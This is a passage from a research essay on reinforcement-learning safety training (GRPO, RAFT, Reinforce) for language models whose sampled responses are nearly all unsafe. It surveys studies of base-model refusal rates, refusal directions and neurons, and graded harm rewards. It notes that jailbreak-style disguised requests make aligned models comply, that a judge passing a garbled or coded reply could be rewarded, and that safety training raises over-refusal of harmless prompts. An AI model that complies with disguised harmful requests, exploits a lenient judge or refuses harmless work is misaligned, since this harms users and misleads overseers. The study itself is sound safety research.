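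*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems. The experimenters drew 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found 190 problems, some with only correct responses and the rest with only incorrect ones. Neither kind gives GRPO a training signal, so when they trained the model on these problems with GRPO, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

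A larger experiment in the same paper is closer to the safety question. It trained three models only on problems that the starting model had failed eight times out of eight. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Model | Before training | Trained on all problems | Trained only on failed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.9 | 37.6 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.1 | 46.7 | 35.5 |
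| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 21.3 | 20.8 | 19.7 |

The two Qwen models gained a lot from training on the full dataset and almost nothing from training on the failed problems. DeepSeek's model gained from neither, so its results are weak evidence. A model can fail a problem eight times and still solve it later, and the models must have solved some of these problems during training, but those rare successes weren't enough to help.

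A single safe response changes the picture. If a fraction $q$ of a group is safe and the rewards are +1 and −1, the standard deviation is $\sigma = 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Safe responses get an advantage of $2(1-q)/\sigma$ and unsafe ones get $-2q/\sigma$. The average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is therefore

$$q \cdot \frac{2(1-q)}{\sigma} + (1-q)\cdot\frac{2q}{\sigma} = \frac{4q(1-q)}{\sigma} = \sigma$$

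Jiang and colleagues prove that if no $\nabla_\theta \rho_i$ is longer than $M$, the gradient without the KL penalty can't be longer than $M\sigma$. This bound is zero when every response in the group is unsafe, $0.87M$ when one in four is safe, and reaches its maximum of $M$ when half are safe. In a group of four with one safe response, that response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

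The large weight GRPO gives a lone success helps only if the judge scored that response correctly. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, a model was rewarded on one hard geometry problem for answering "40" with no working. Training on that problem alone cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 and lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 65% to 48%. A safety judge that passed one garbled or coded reply in an otherwise unsafe group could cause similar trouble, because GRPO would give that reply the largest weight.

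Groups with equal scores are also common. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged 16,882 steps of an ordinary GRPO run on mathematics with eight responses per prompt, and 59% of the steps produced groups with no variation in reward. The share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. These groups include some in which every response was correct, so the equivalent figure in safety training would not show whether a model had become safe on a prompt or had never responded to it safely.

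When every sampled response is unsafe, trainers can sample more or move on to other prompts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until a group contains both successes and failures, which would take 100 samples on average if 1% of responses are safe. Jiang and colleagues' own method, VIGOR, instead starts with two responses per prompt and gives more samples to the prompts whose rewards vary most. In mathematics, this reached the same accuracy with up to 2.3 times fewer samples. But a prompt with a 1% safe-response rate has only a 2% chance of showing any variation in two samples, so VIGOR would usually give its extra samples to other prompts. That is sensible for raising the average score on a mathematics test, but less so when the neglected prompts are the ones on which a model always gives harmful help.

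### When more samples don't restore the signal

The zero-advantage result concerns the particular responses that a trainer happened to draw. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a related result about all the responses that a model could give. Let $V(x)$ be the model's expected reward on prompt $x$, and let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the reward across its whole distribution of responses. Then

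$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's token scores react to a change in its weights. If nearly all the probability lies on responses with about the same reward, the gradient is small, however bad that reward is. PPO has the same problem. Drawing more responses would only measure this small gradient more accurately.

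With rewards of +1 and −1, the standard deviation of the reward is about 0.2 when the safe-response rate $p$ is 1% and 0.02 when it is 0.01%. The upper bound on the gradient therefore shrinks by a factor of about 4.6 between these rates, but the true gradient can shrink much faster. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response, the gradient for the safe response's score is $2p(1-p)$, which shrinks by a factor of about 100.

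Razin and colleagues then looked for the problem in GRUE, a collection of text-generation tasks, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven datasets, responses to many inputs earned low rewards on average, with almost no variation. Reinforcement learning barely improved those responses, while supervised fine-tuning did better. Controlled experiments ruled out insufficient exploration as the explanation. The researchers didn't study refusals, but they expect vanishing gradients when someone tries to reverse a model's existing behaviour. Teaching refusal to a model that complies with every harmful request is a clear example.

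A higher learning rate, a different temperature and an entropy bonus all failed to solve the problem, but a short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand worked. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1% of the inputs let later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them. Supervised fine-tuning works here because its gradient doesn't depend on how much the rewards vary. RAFT's gradient doesn't either, so RAFT still makes a substantial update when every response in a group is unsafe, but the update is towards the mildest harmful answer. The supervised fine-tuning helped because people supplied good responses from outside the model.

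### Pushing down every response

The simplest policy-gradient method, Reinforce, uses the reward as the weight $w_i$. Most versions first subtract a baseline, such as the group's average. Without a baseline, the four shoplifting responses have weights of −0.9, −0.8, −0.6 and −0.3, so the update makes all of them less probable. Other responses gain the probability these four lose, but the reward doesn't determine which ones.

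A toy model makes this concrete. Suppose it stores one adjustable score for each possible response and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax. The four sampled responses have a probability of 10% each, another unsafe response has 59%, and the only safe response has 1%. One gradient step, averaged over the four samples and with a step size of 1, has these effects:

| Response | Before | No baseline | GRPO with graded scores |
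|---|---|---|---|
| Security tags (−0.9) | 10% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Distracting the staff (−0.8) | 10% | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Busiest hour (−0.6) | 10% | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Staying calm (−0.3) | 10% | 8.0% | 14.5% |
| Unsafe, not sampled | 59% | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| Safe, not sampled | 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Without a baseline, the unsampled unsafe response gains the most probability, and the safe response becomes rarer. This happens because a negative weight on one response raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probability, so most of the increase goes to responses the model was already likely to produce. If the four samples had a probability of 24% each and the safe response had the remaining 4%, the same step would raise the safe response to 4.1%. Penalizing unsafe responses therefore works better once the samples cover most of what the model is likely to produce. Real networks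 share weights between responses, so the numbers would differ, but the probability would still not automatically go to safe responses.

The effect of Reinforce without a baseline also depends on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 1 to each of the four scores would make them all positive, and training would then make all four responses more probable. GRPO doesn't have this problem because it subtracts the average score.

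If every possible response scored −1, updates without a baseline would average out to zero over many draws. Any single update would still move the model, but the movement would be noise. This may help explain a result from Xiong and colleagues, who compared several variants of Reinforce on mathematics problems. They sampled four responses per problem and scored each one +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Training on problems where all four responses were wrong significantly harmed the model. GRPO's advantage over plain Reinforce came mainly from ignoring those problems, while its division by the standard deviation made little difference.

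Xiong and colleagues' own variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops every problem on which the four answers are all wrong or all right. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base, it reached an average accuracy of 56.4%, about the same as GRPO and above plain Reinforce's 53.9%. On LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, it reached 28.5%. Plain Reinforce reached 24.2% on that model, lower than the 25.9% of RAFT, which ignores wrong answers. They suggest that labeling an answer simply as "wrong" is too coarse, and that unlearning wrong answers is less stable than imitating right ones.

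In safety training, skipping a group of sampled responses that are all unsafe is usually better than punishing each one equally. But the model's behaviour on the skipped prompts then depends on what it learns from the rest of its training.

### Graded harm scores

A model that starts with no safe responses could still reach them gradually, because some unsafe responses are worse than others and a reward that reflects the differences ranks the less harmful ones higher. If training moves the model from specific advice about security tags to vague advice about stealing, its next responses may include some that are vaguer still, and eventually one that doesn't help anyone steal.

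Liu and colleagues show that graded rewards can provide a training signal in mathematics even when every sampled final answer is wrong. Their method breaks a hard problem into a chain of smaller questions and gives partial credit for answering them in order, so responses with wrong final answers can still receive different scores. If there are three smaller questions and a response gets only the first two right, it earns a third of the full reward. With Qwen3-8B-Instruct and one of their two training sets, this training stage raised average accuracy to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards.

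The analogy with safety is limited because a mildly harmful response isn't a step towards a refusal in the way that answering the smaller questions is a step towards the final answer. A response that advises a thief to stay calm still accepts the request, and its opening words may be closer to those of detailed instructions than to "I can't help with that". Liu and colleagues also wrote their smaller questions in advance and put them in the prompt, so the model got help from the prompt as well as a finer score.

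The toy model has the same limitation. GRPO's advantages add up to zero, so its update mostly moves probability among the four sampled responses. The mildest response rose from 10% to 14.5%, while the safe one stayed at about 1%. Only shared weights could make an increase in mild responses also increase safe ones, an effect that would fall under transmission in Price's equation.

GRPO also exaggerates small differences in score. Scores of −0.900, −0.899, −0.897 and −0.894 have gaps a hundred times smaller than those in the example, but they produce the same four advantages. The bound of $M\sigma$ doesn't apply here because it assumes a two-valued reward. The average size of these advantages is 0.87, about the same as in a group with one safe response and three unsafe ones. GRPO can therefore give a slight difference between harmful responses as much weight as the appearance of a safe one,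 even if that difference is an error in the reward model.

Graded scores seem most likely to lead to safety when the reward ranks every safe response above every unsafe one and the model's milder unsafe responses resemble its safe ones. A request that mixes a harmful question with a harmless one might meet both conditions, since the model could drop the harmful part gradually. If the mildest harmful response is a stable habit, such as a vague tip with a warning attached, the model could keep giving it after training. I expect both outcomes to occur on different prompts, but we can't tell from the experiments in mathematics how often each would.

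### Learning from unsafe responses

A trainer can also use the unsafe responses as examples of what not to write. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2025) did this for safety training in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*. They first fine-tuned base models on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and collected 1,000 harmful responses from the resulting models to toxic prompts. They then trained the base models again on 20,000 Alpaca examples, adding a penalty for imitating the harmful responses but supplying no safe responses to toxic prompts.

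They tried two penalties. The simpler one lowers the probability of the exact harmful response. Its weakness is that the model can switch to a synonym and carry on. The other penalty uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens, in which tokens with similar meanings tend to lie close together. For each position in a harmful response, it compares the embedding $e_{y_t}$ of the harmful token with the average embedding of the model's predictions:

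$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \Big\| e_{y_t} - \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, e_v \Big\|^2$$

Minimising this loss pushes the model's predictions away from the harmful token and from tokens with similar meanings. Lu and colleagues derive the loss as a lower bound on the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

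They tested the models on 518 toxic prompts and compared them with models trained on safe responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. The table gives the number of harmful responses, as counted by OpenAI's moderation tool:

| Method | Llama 7B, 1,000 examples | Llama 7B, 100 examples | Llama 13B, 1,000 examples | Llama 13B, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding penalty on unsafe responses | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
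| Probability penalty on unsafe responses | 0 | 55 | 2 | 74 |
| Fine-tuning on safe responses | 14 | 80 | 5 | 75 |

With 100 examples, the embedding penalty left far fewer harmful responses than fine-tuning on safe responses did, while the probability penalty was only somewhat better than that fine-tuning for Llama 7B and about the same for Llama 13B. The embedding penalty also didn't damage the model's ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval, which compares responses with those of an older model, Llama 7B won 57% of comparisons with the embedding penalty and 56% after plain fine-tuning.

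The trained models also began to refuse requests, although Lu and colleagues had put no refusals in the training data. XSTest is a set of prompts that includes 250 harmless requests with alarming wording (such as how to kill a Python process). The models refused more of these harmless requests as they became safer, and the relationship between safety and these refusals was about the same as for models trained on safe responses.

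This is some of the best evidence against a strict version of the claim that a model must already produce some safe responses before training can make it safe. But it doesn't show that training can create refusals where there were none, because Lu and colleagues didn't establish that the starting models never refused. The penalty may have removed the usual answer and left a rare refusal as the most likely alternative. The result also doesn't show that reward-ranked fine-tuning would work in this case, because that method has no step that makes a response less probable.

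The 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples were probably essential because they keep the model writing fluent answers while the penalty suppresses harmful ones. The penalty only rewards distance from harmful tokens, so a model could also satisfy it by writing nonsense. The balance can fail. When Lu and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary refusals by adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained toxic words, with answers from another model, safety got worse. When they strengthened the penalty to compensate, Llama 7B began to give answers that weren't in English. A test that only counts harmful responses could count some degenerate text as a success.

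In the shoplifting example, this method would make the model less likely to produce any of the four responses, including the advice to stay calm. Whether it then wrote about food banks or produced nonsense would depend on the rest of its training data and the strength of the penalty.

### Signals from token entropy

Some methods for mathematics use the model's own uncertainty as a signal when the rewards provide none. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, start from the idea that a wrong solution may begin well. When every response to a problem is wrong, they split the responses into steps and calculate the average token entropy of each partial solution. They then put the lowest-entropy partial solution back into the prompt and sample new endings. They argue that sound reasoning tends to come with less uncertainty than confused reasoning.

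If $p_0$ is the chance of success from scratch and $q(s)$ is the chance of success after the partial response $s$, then $p_0$ is the average of $q(s)$ over all the partial responses the model might write. At least one partial response must therefore give a chance of success at least as high as starting over, and usually some give a higher one. This also limits what the method can do for safety, because if $p_0$ is exactly zero, $q(s)$ is zero for every partial response that the model can write itself.

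Choosing the right partial response is the hard part. Across 600 partial solutions to hard problems, Hu and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.23 between entropy and the chance of success, although this was stronger than the correlations for 20 other measures. Used alone, the method raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy with one attempt per problem by 0.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 1.2 points. It did better when combined with a reward for novel correct solutions, which requires some correct solutions to begin with.

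In safety training, low entropy could easily be a poor guide to where to resume sampling. A model that usually complies with harmful requests will have its lowest entropy in phrases like "Sure, here's how", and continuing from there would produce more shoplifting advice. A trainer might do better to resume from high-entropy points, where the model is closest to producing a different response, but that is the opposite of the rule Hu and colleagues tested.

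Yu and colleagues instead compare the model with its reference model, token by token. When every answer in a group is wrong, their method penalises tokens that the model has become more confident about and favours tokens where it has moved away from the reference. In an all-unsafe group, this would discourage harmful responses that the model has become more likely to give. The method would give no training signal at the first step, when the model and its reference are still identical. After that, it would favour moving away from the old answers, but it could favour nonsense as well as refusals.

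## The case that base models nearly always give some safe responses

Groups in which every sampled response is unsafe are a serious problem only if they are common, and with a base model they may not be. A base model learns to imitate text in which many people decline requests, change the subject or misunderstand a question, so it should sometimes do the same when someone asks for harmful help. If so, pretraining nearly always provides the safe responses that reward-ranked fine-tuning needs to start from.

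The evidence that base models nearly always give some safe responses is good for averages over many prompts. It is much weaker for the individual prompts with which a base model usually complies, and those prompts most need safety training.

### Refusals before any safety training

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench safety test to three base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the last of these before they ran RAFT. Kissane's team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and so gives one response per prompt. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

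On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended on what the user asked for.

The results also depended on the text around the request. Qwen's base model worked with the template that its chat version uses to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the team adjusted the template. For LLaMA, the team left out the system prompt (a standing instruction at the top of a conversation) that its chat version, Vicuna, normally receives. That prompt describes a polite assistant, which might have led the model to refuse. The team warns against relying much on the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's response a lot.

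They then tested whether base and chat models refuse through the same internal mechanism. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. The team averaged these over 32 harmful instructions and over 32 harmless ones, and called the difference the refusal direction. Adding it to the activations at one layer made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests, and could make them refuse harmless ones too. Directions from the chat models also worked in the base models. When the team removed the direction from every layer of the Qwen and Gemma base models, the refusals almost disappeared. In these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that had already formed in pretraining.

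LLaMA 1 refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, without Vicuna's long moral explanations. Adding the direction from LLaMA's own activations often produced what the team calls an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. Removing the direction did not stop LLaMA from refusing. Its refusals may not depend on a single direction, although LLaMA was also a weaker model that sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering.

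### Whether these are really base models

Several readers of the post doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that developers now filter pretraining data and add synthetic text to it. The developers of Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the experiment, used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining data, and mixed in instructions paired with answers. Google filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe text. Filtering could raise the refusal rate even if nobody added refusals, because removing harmful answers leaves refusals as a larger share of the replies to harmful requests. Conversations copied from ChatGPT could raise the refusal rate further.

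LLaMA 1 is evidence that such data isn't the full explanation, since its developers collected its web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. One of the team later checked Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that also predates ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With Vicuna's system prompt it refused 100%, though many of the refusals were incompetent.

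That jump from 13% to 100% suggests that a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on which character's words it is continuing. One reader of the post said that assistants often refuse harmful instructions, so a model that predicts an assistant's next words should refuse too. Another replied that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous replies from a "henchman".

Where the refusals come from matters little to someone running RAFT on a particular model, because the method can select a safe response wherever the model learned it. It does affect how far the finding generalises, because if many of the refusals result from developers' choices about data, a base model built from different data could refuse much less. Developers can also deliberately raise the refusal rate. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections to pretraining, which cut the success rate of attacks on a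 base model from 9.9% to 2.9% in one version and 1.0% in another.

### Newer base models

Two studies from 2026 measured refusals in other base models. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, used harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, while *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) used 200 from GuidedBench. Here are their results beside the 2024 average:

| Base model | Source of the requests | Refused |
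|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | JailbreakBench | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | BeaverTails | 16% |
| Qwen | GuidedBench | 97.5% |
| LLaMA | GuidedBench | 47.5% |
| Ministral | GuidedBench | 29.5% |

No model in the table has a safe-response rate close to zero. The rates vary widely, though, and the two Qwen results differ too much for a single rate to describe "Qwen base models." *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests that safety filtering or safety examples in pretraining may explain the high rates.

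Refusals are only one kind of safe response. Yu, Huang and colleagues found that the three models in their study gave harmful help in 33% to 48% of their responses to HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The other 52% to 67% included refusals and answers that were harmless for some other reason.

The same team looked for the parts of each base model that produce its refusals. They froze the weights and searched for a small set of neurons, less than 1% of the model, that could produce refusals of harmful requests on its own and without which the model would comply. All three models refused every BeaverTails request with only this set switched on, and none with it switched off. On HarmBench, switching it off raised the rate of harmful help to between 88% and 91%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

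The perfect refusal rate is weaker evidence than it seems because the search favored small sets of neurons that reproduced refusals, and choosing which neurons to keep is itself a kind of training. Separate searches on one model also found sets that overlapped by only 26%. The effect of switching the neurons off is better evidence that base models have a working mechanism for refusal, although the search also favored sets whose removal left the model complying.

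### A share of prompts is not a rate for each prompt

Greedy decoding gives one response per prompt, so the 48% in the 2024 study is a share of prompts, not the safe-response rate *p* on any one of them. Two models with very different values of *p* could produce the same figure.

Suppose both models refuse 48 of 100 requests under greedy decoding. On each of the other 52, the first model would refuse 20% of the time when sampled, and the second 0.01%. A trainer who drew eight samples per prompt would find a refusal from the first model for about 43 of the 52 prompts, and almost certainly none from the second. If the second model gave no other safe responses, RAFT with ranking would then train it on 52 harmful responses, more than half of its training set.

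The 48 refused prompts need training least, so whether the condition is met depends on how the base model responds to the other 52. Greedy decoding gives almost no evidence about this, because it produces only one response per prompt.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) comes closer to the right measurement. It samples eight responses from Olmo-3-7B-Base to each of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, at a temperature of 0.6, and uses a judge that labels refusal and harm separately. Its standard deviations describe how much the average over all prompts varies between draws. A trainer would want to know how many prompts got no refusals in eight draws, which the standard deviations don't show. Even a prompt with no refusals in eight draws could have a refusal rate of up to about 31%, so taking more samples per prompt would be more informative.

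Researchers have more often sampled repeatedly from aligned models, which have already had safety training. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four such models on 876 harmful prompts, collecting 20 responses per prompt from each model by using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts had responses with different labels. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, the label of a single response matched the label from repeated sampling 90.3% of the time.

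One of Larsen's findings supports the optimistic view. Within each model, the prompts that drew more compliance also had less consistent labels, so an aligned model that often complies with a request may still sometimes refuse it. For example, one request for harmful instructions drew eight compliant responses, nine partial ones and three refusals. But much of the inconsistency in Llama 3.1 8B came from requests for copyrighted text, where compliance isn't obviously harmful. The models also refused between 79% and 93% of the time overall, so the study mostly describes how often models that usually refuse will comply. For a base model that usually complies, the question is how often it will refuse.

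Other studies also find that a single response can misrepresent how a model responds to a prompt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding, using a temperature of 2, which is well above the range that trainers normally use. Within four tokens, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal phrase. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled many chains of reasoning for each harmful prompt and found that the harm scores of the final answers varied within a single prompt. The scores varied less once the reasoning was fixed, so for these models much of the variation arises before the answer begins.

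### Confused answers

Counting by opening phrase misses a safe response that recommends a food bank without apologising first, and it accepts an unsafe one that says "I'm sorry" and then explains how to defeat a security tag. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, encountered both problems when they measured refusals, so they wrote detailed instructions for a language-model judge. On 120 test examples, half of them difficult cases of this kind, the judge classified 98% correctly.

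A base model's safe responses can also be poor. If someone asks how to shoplift and the model repeats the question, writes nonsense or claims not to know what a shop is, the response is safe, but training on it would teach the model to give confused answers. Pythia had a 100% refusal rate, but many of those responses were claims of incompetence.

A clear refusal should outrank a muddled one in the same group. But if the muddled response is the only safe one, a judge that checks only for harm would keep it, and the model would learn to act confused about theft.

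The judge may not count a confused response as safe. In the Olmo experiment, the "harmful" label also covered responses that only repeated the request or began to comply. A trainer who used that judge would find fewer safe responses than one who counted every response without harmful content as safe.

For these reasons, a base model can offer fewer good training examples than its refusal rate suggests, even when it responds safely more often than it refuses. Before RAFT, a weak model might need supervised fine-tuning on ordinary conversations to make its responses coherent.

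### The probability of a refusal nobody has seen

Sampling is a slow way to learn about rare refusals. A quicker way is to write a refusal and add up the log-probabilities the model gives each token. The total is the log-probability that the model would produce that exact text.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, did this with the sentence "I can't fulfill that request.", which is seven tokens long. They had rewritten harmless instructions so that an aligned model would be more inclined to refuse them. For 658 of the rewrites, the model's actual response still contained no detectable refusal. They compared the probability of the fixed sentence after these rewrites with its probability after the original instructions:

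| Text | Log-probability, original | Log-probability, rewritten | Typical probability, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | −22.3 | −5.9 | 0.28% |
| The whole sentence | −24.5 | −8.4 | 0.023% |

The last column converts the average log-probability back into a probability. The whole sentence typically had a chance of about one in 44 billion after an original instruction and about one in 4,300 after a rewrite, which is ten million times as high. Even so, anyone who read the model's responses would have seen no refusals.

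Only the second probability is high enough for a trainer to expect to sample the sentence. In a RAFT round with 65,536 samples, a sentence with a probability of one in 4,300 should appear about 15 times, while one with a probability of one in 44 billion would almost certainly not appear. In the idealised recursion with K = 8, a safe-response rate that starts at one in 4,300 would exceed 99% after five rounds.

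The true refusal rate may be much higher than either figure, because a model can refuse in many ways. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues made four sets of 100 rewritten instructions with increasingly likely refusals, and reported both the average loss per token (the negative log-probability) and the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct actually refused. Multiplying the loss by seven gives the implied probability of the exact sentence:

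| Average loss per token | Implied probability of the sentence | Prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 0.02% | 6% |
| 0.89 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 0.58 | 1.7% | 49% |
| 0.26 | 16% | 88% |

The probability of one sentence rises and falls with the refusal rate, but it is far too low as an estimate of it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reduces this problem by adding up the probabilities of a whole set $S$ of refusals:

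$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

If no refusal in the set is the beginning of another, the sum is a lower bound on the chance that the model's response to prompt $x$ starts with a refusal. The sum doesn't count redirections and harmless answers, which would also add to the safe-response rate.

These log-probabilities show that a refusal can be likely enough to turn up in sampling even if no one has seen it. They don't show that this holds for base models on harmful requests, because the model had already been through safety training, the instructions were harmless, and the search that wrote them was designed to make this particular sentence more likely. Running the same calculation on a base model for the 52 requests it doesn't refuse would take little compute and would test the optimistic view much more directly than another count of greedy refusals.

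### Starting models for which the view is weakest

Developers often fine-tune a model to follow instructions before any safety training. If they reward only helpfulness, the model may lose the tendency to refuse that it learned in pretraining. A model trained to help with everything is the most likely to give eight harmful responses out of eight.

Published evidence on such models is indirect. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, so even this permissive model left about 30% unanswered. But Mistral hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, and the training data may have included some safety examples. A reader of Kissane and colleagues' post suggested that models trained only for helpfulness keep some of the base model's reluctance, but gave no measurements.

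The *SafeEvo* experiment roughly approximated a model without refusals by switching off the refusal neurons in the three base models. They then refused less than 1% of HarmBench requests, yet between 9% and 12% of their responses still gave no harmful help. If that rate were the same for every prompt, a trainer who drew 32 samples per prompt would usually find at least one safe response. But the safe responses may have been concentrated on a few prompts, and some may have been safe only because switching off neurons had damaged the models' writing.

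Aligned models, by contrast, reliably refuse plain requests but often comply when a user hides the request in a story or a role-play. In *Adaptive and Explicit &lt;safe&gt;*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It gave unsafe responses to 1.9% of the plain requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. For a smaller DeepSeek model, the figures were 35.2% and 49.9%. A high refusal rate on plain requests therefore doesn't guarantee safe samples for disguised ones.

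The models could often recognise the danger afterwards. For each request that had produced an unsafe response, Miao and colleagues showed the model the request and its own reasoning, and asked whether it had considered safety properly. Depending on the model and test, it identified the risk in 45% to 100% of cases, an ability they call latent safety awareness. The 100% is for Qwen3-8B on XSTest, where the model had failed on only one of 200 prompts. The 45%, for the DeepSeek model on disguised requests, is based on many more cases. The check doesn't measure how often the models would wrongly flag harmless requests, since it covered only those that had led to unsafe responses.

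A model with latent safety awareness may be able to write a safe response under a different prompt, but it may still produce none when a trainer samples under the disguised request alone. To address this, Miao and colleagues first fine-tuned models on safety checks that the models had written when asked. They then drew four responses to each of 20,000 disguised requests and kept only the requests whose responses had clearly different scores. Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe responses to WildJailbreak fell from 42.8% to 23.2%.

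Base models also seem able to recognise unsafe requests before they can respond to them well. An and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on 1,000 ordinary responses and 100 to 500 refusals, but removed the user instructions so the models couldn't see which requests were being refused. The models still learned to refuse unsafe requests, at rates approaching those of models trained on instructions and responses together, and they didn't refuse harmless requests much more often. Pretraining must have taught them much of the difference between unsafe and harmless requests. But the refusals came from an existing safety dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how often the base models would have written good ones themselves.

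## The case that safe responses to other prompts are enough

Suppose a model always helps with shoplifting but sometimes refuses to help with burglary. A trainer who samples eight responses to each prompt will find refusals only for burglary. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, training on those refusals can also change how it responds to the shoplifting prompt.

The starting model may therefore need to produce safe responses to only some unsafe prompts. Experiments outside safety support this well, and in some of them a model goes from no observed successes on a task to solving most of it. How far the change spreads depends on whether the same strategy works both on prompts where the model already sometimes succeeds and on prompts where it doesn't. The most relevant safety experiment began with a refusal rate near zero, but its design doesn't show where the new refusals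 came from.

### How training on one prompt affects another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derived a formula for this effect in a simplified language model. The model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. They had mathematics in mind, but the strategies could also be "comply" and "refuse". A fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ describes each prompt $x$, and the overlap between a new prompt $x'$ and a training prompt $x_i$ is

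$$c(x', x_i) = \frac{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x_i) \rangle}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}$$

After reinforcement learning on $n$ training prompts, the probability of strategy $z$ on the new prompt is

$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)} \right]^{c(x', x_i)}$$

If training makes refusal more common on a burglary prompt, it also makes refusal more common on any prompt that overlaps with it, even if the trainer never samples a response to the overlapping prompt.

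For example, suppose training raises the refusal rate on each burglary prompt from 20% to 99%, which multiplies the odds of refusal by 396. Suppose also that the model initially refuses the shoplifting request 0.01% of the time, and that request's overlap with each burglary prompt is 0.5. Training on one burglary prompt would raise the refusal rate for shoplifting to 0.2%, three would raise it to 44% and four to 94%. With no overlap, it would stay at 0.01%.

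Even a small amount of transfer can help. With 32 samples, a trainer has a 0.3% chance of finding a refusal at the original refusal rate, and a 6% chance if transfer raises that rate to 0.2%. Once refusals appear, RAFT can select them and train on them directly.

The formula still multiplies the starting probability, so a strategy that starts at exactly zero stays there, though softmax rules out exact zeros in practice. The more serious limitation is that the features are fixed, whereas fine-tuning a real network changes how it represents prompts.

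Cheng and colleagues also analysed supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to RAFT. In their model, the new prompt ends up with only the strategies that have the most support among the training examples for overlapping prompts. This gives thresholding an advantage over ranking. If all eight responses about shoplifting are harmful, ranking still trains the model on one of them, which works against any refusals carried over from burglary. A threshold drops the prompt, so nothing in the training set works against those refusals.

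### A graph search that starts at zero

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested transfer on a task that their starting model never solved. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that already follows instructions, to find paths through star-shaped graphs, in which several branches run outward from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes and names the central node and the node at the end of one branch. The model reasons step by step, then gives the path between the two, and earns a reward only if the whole path is correct.

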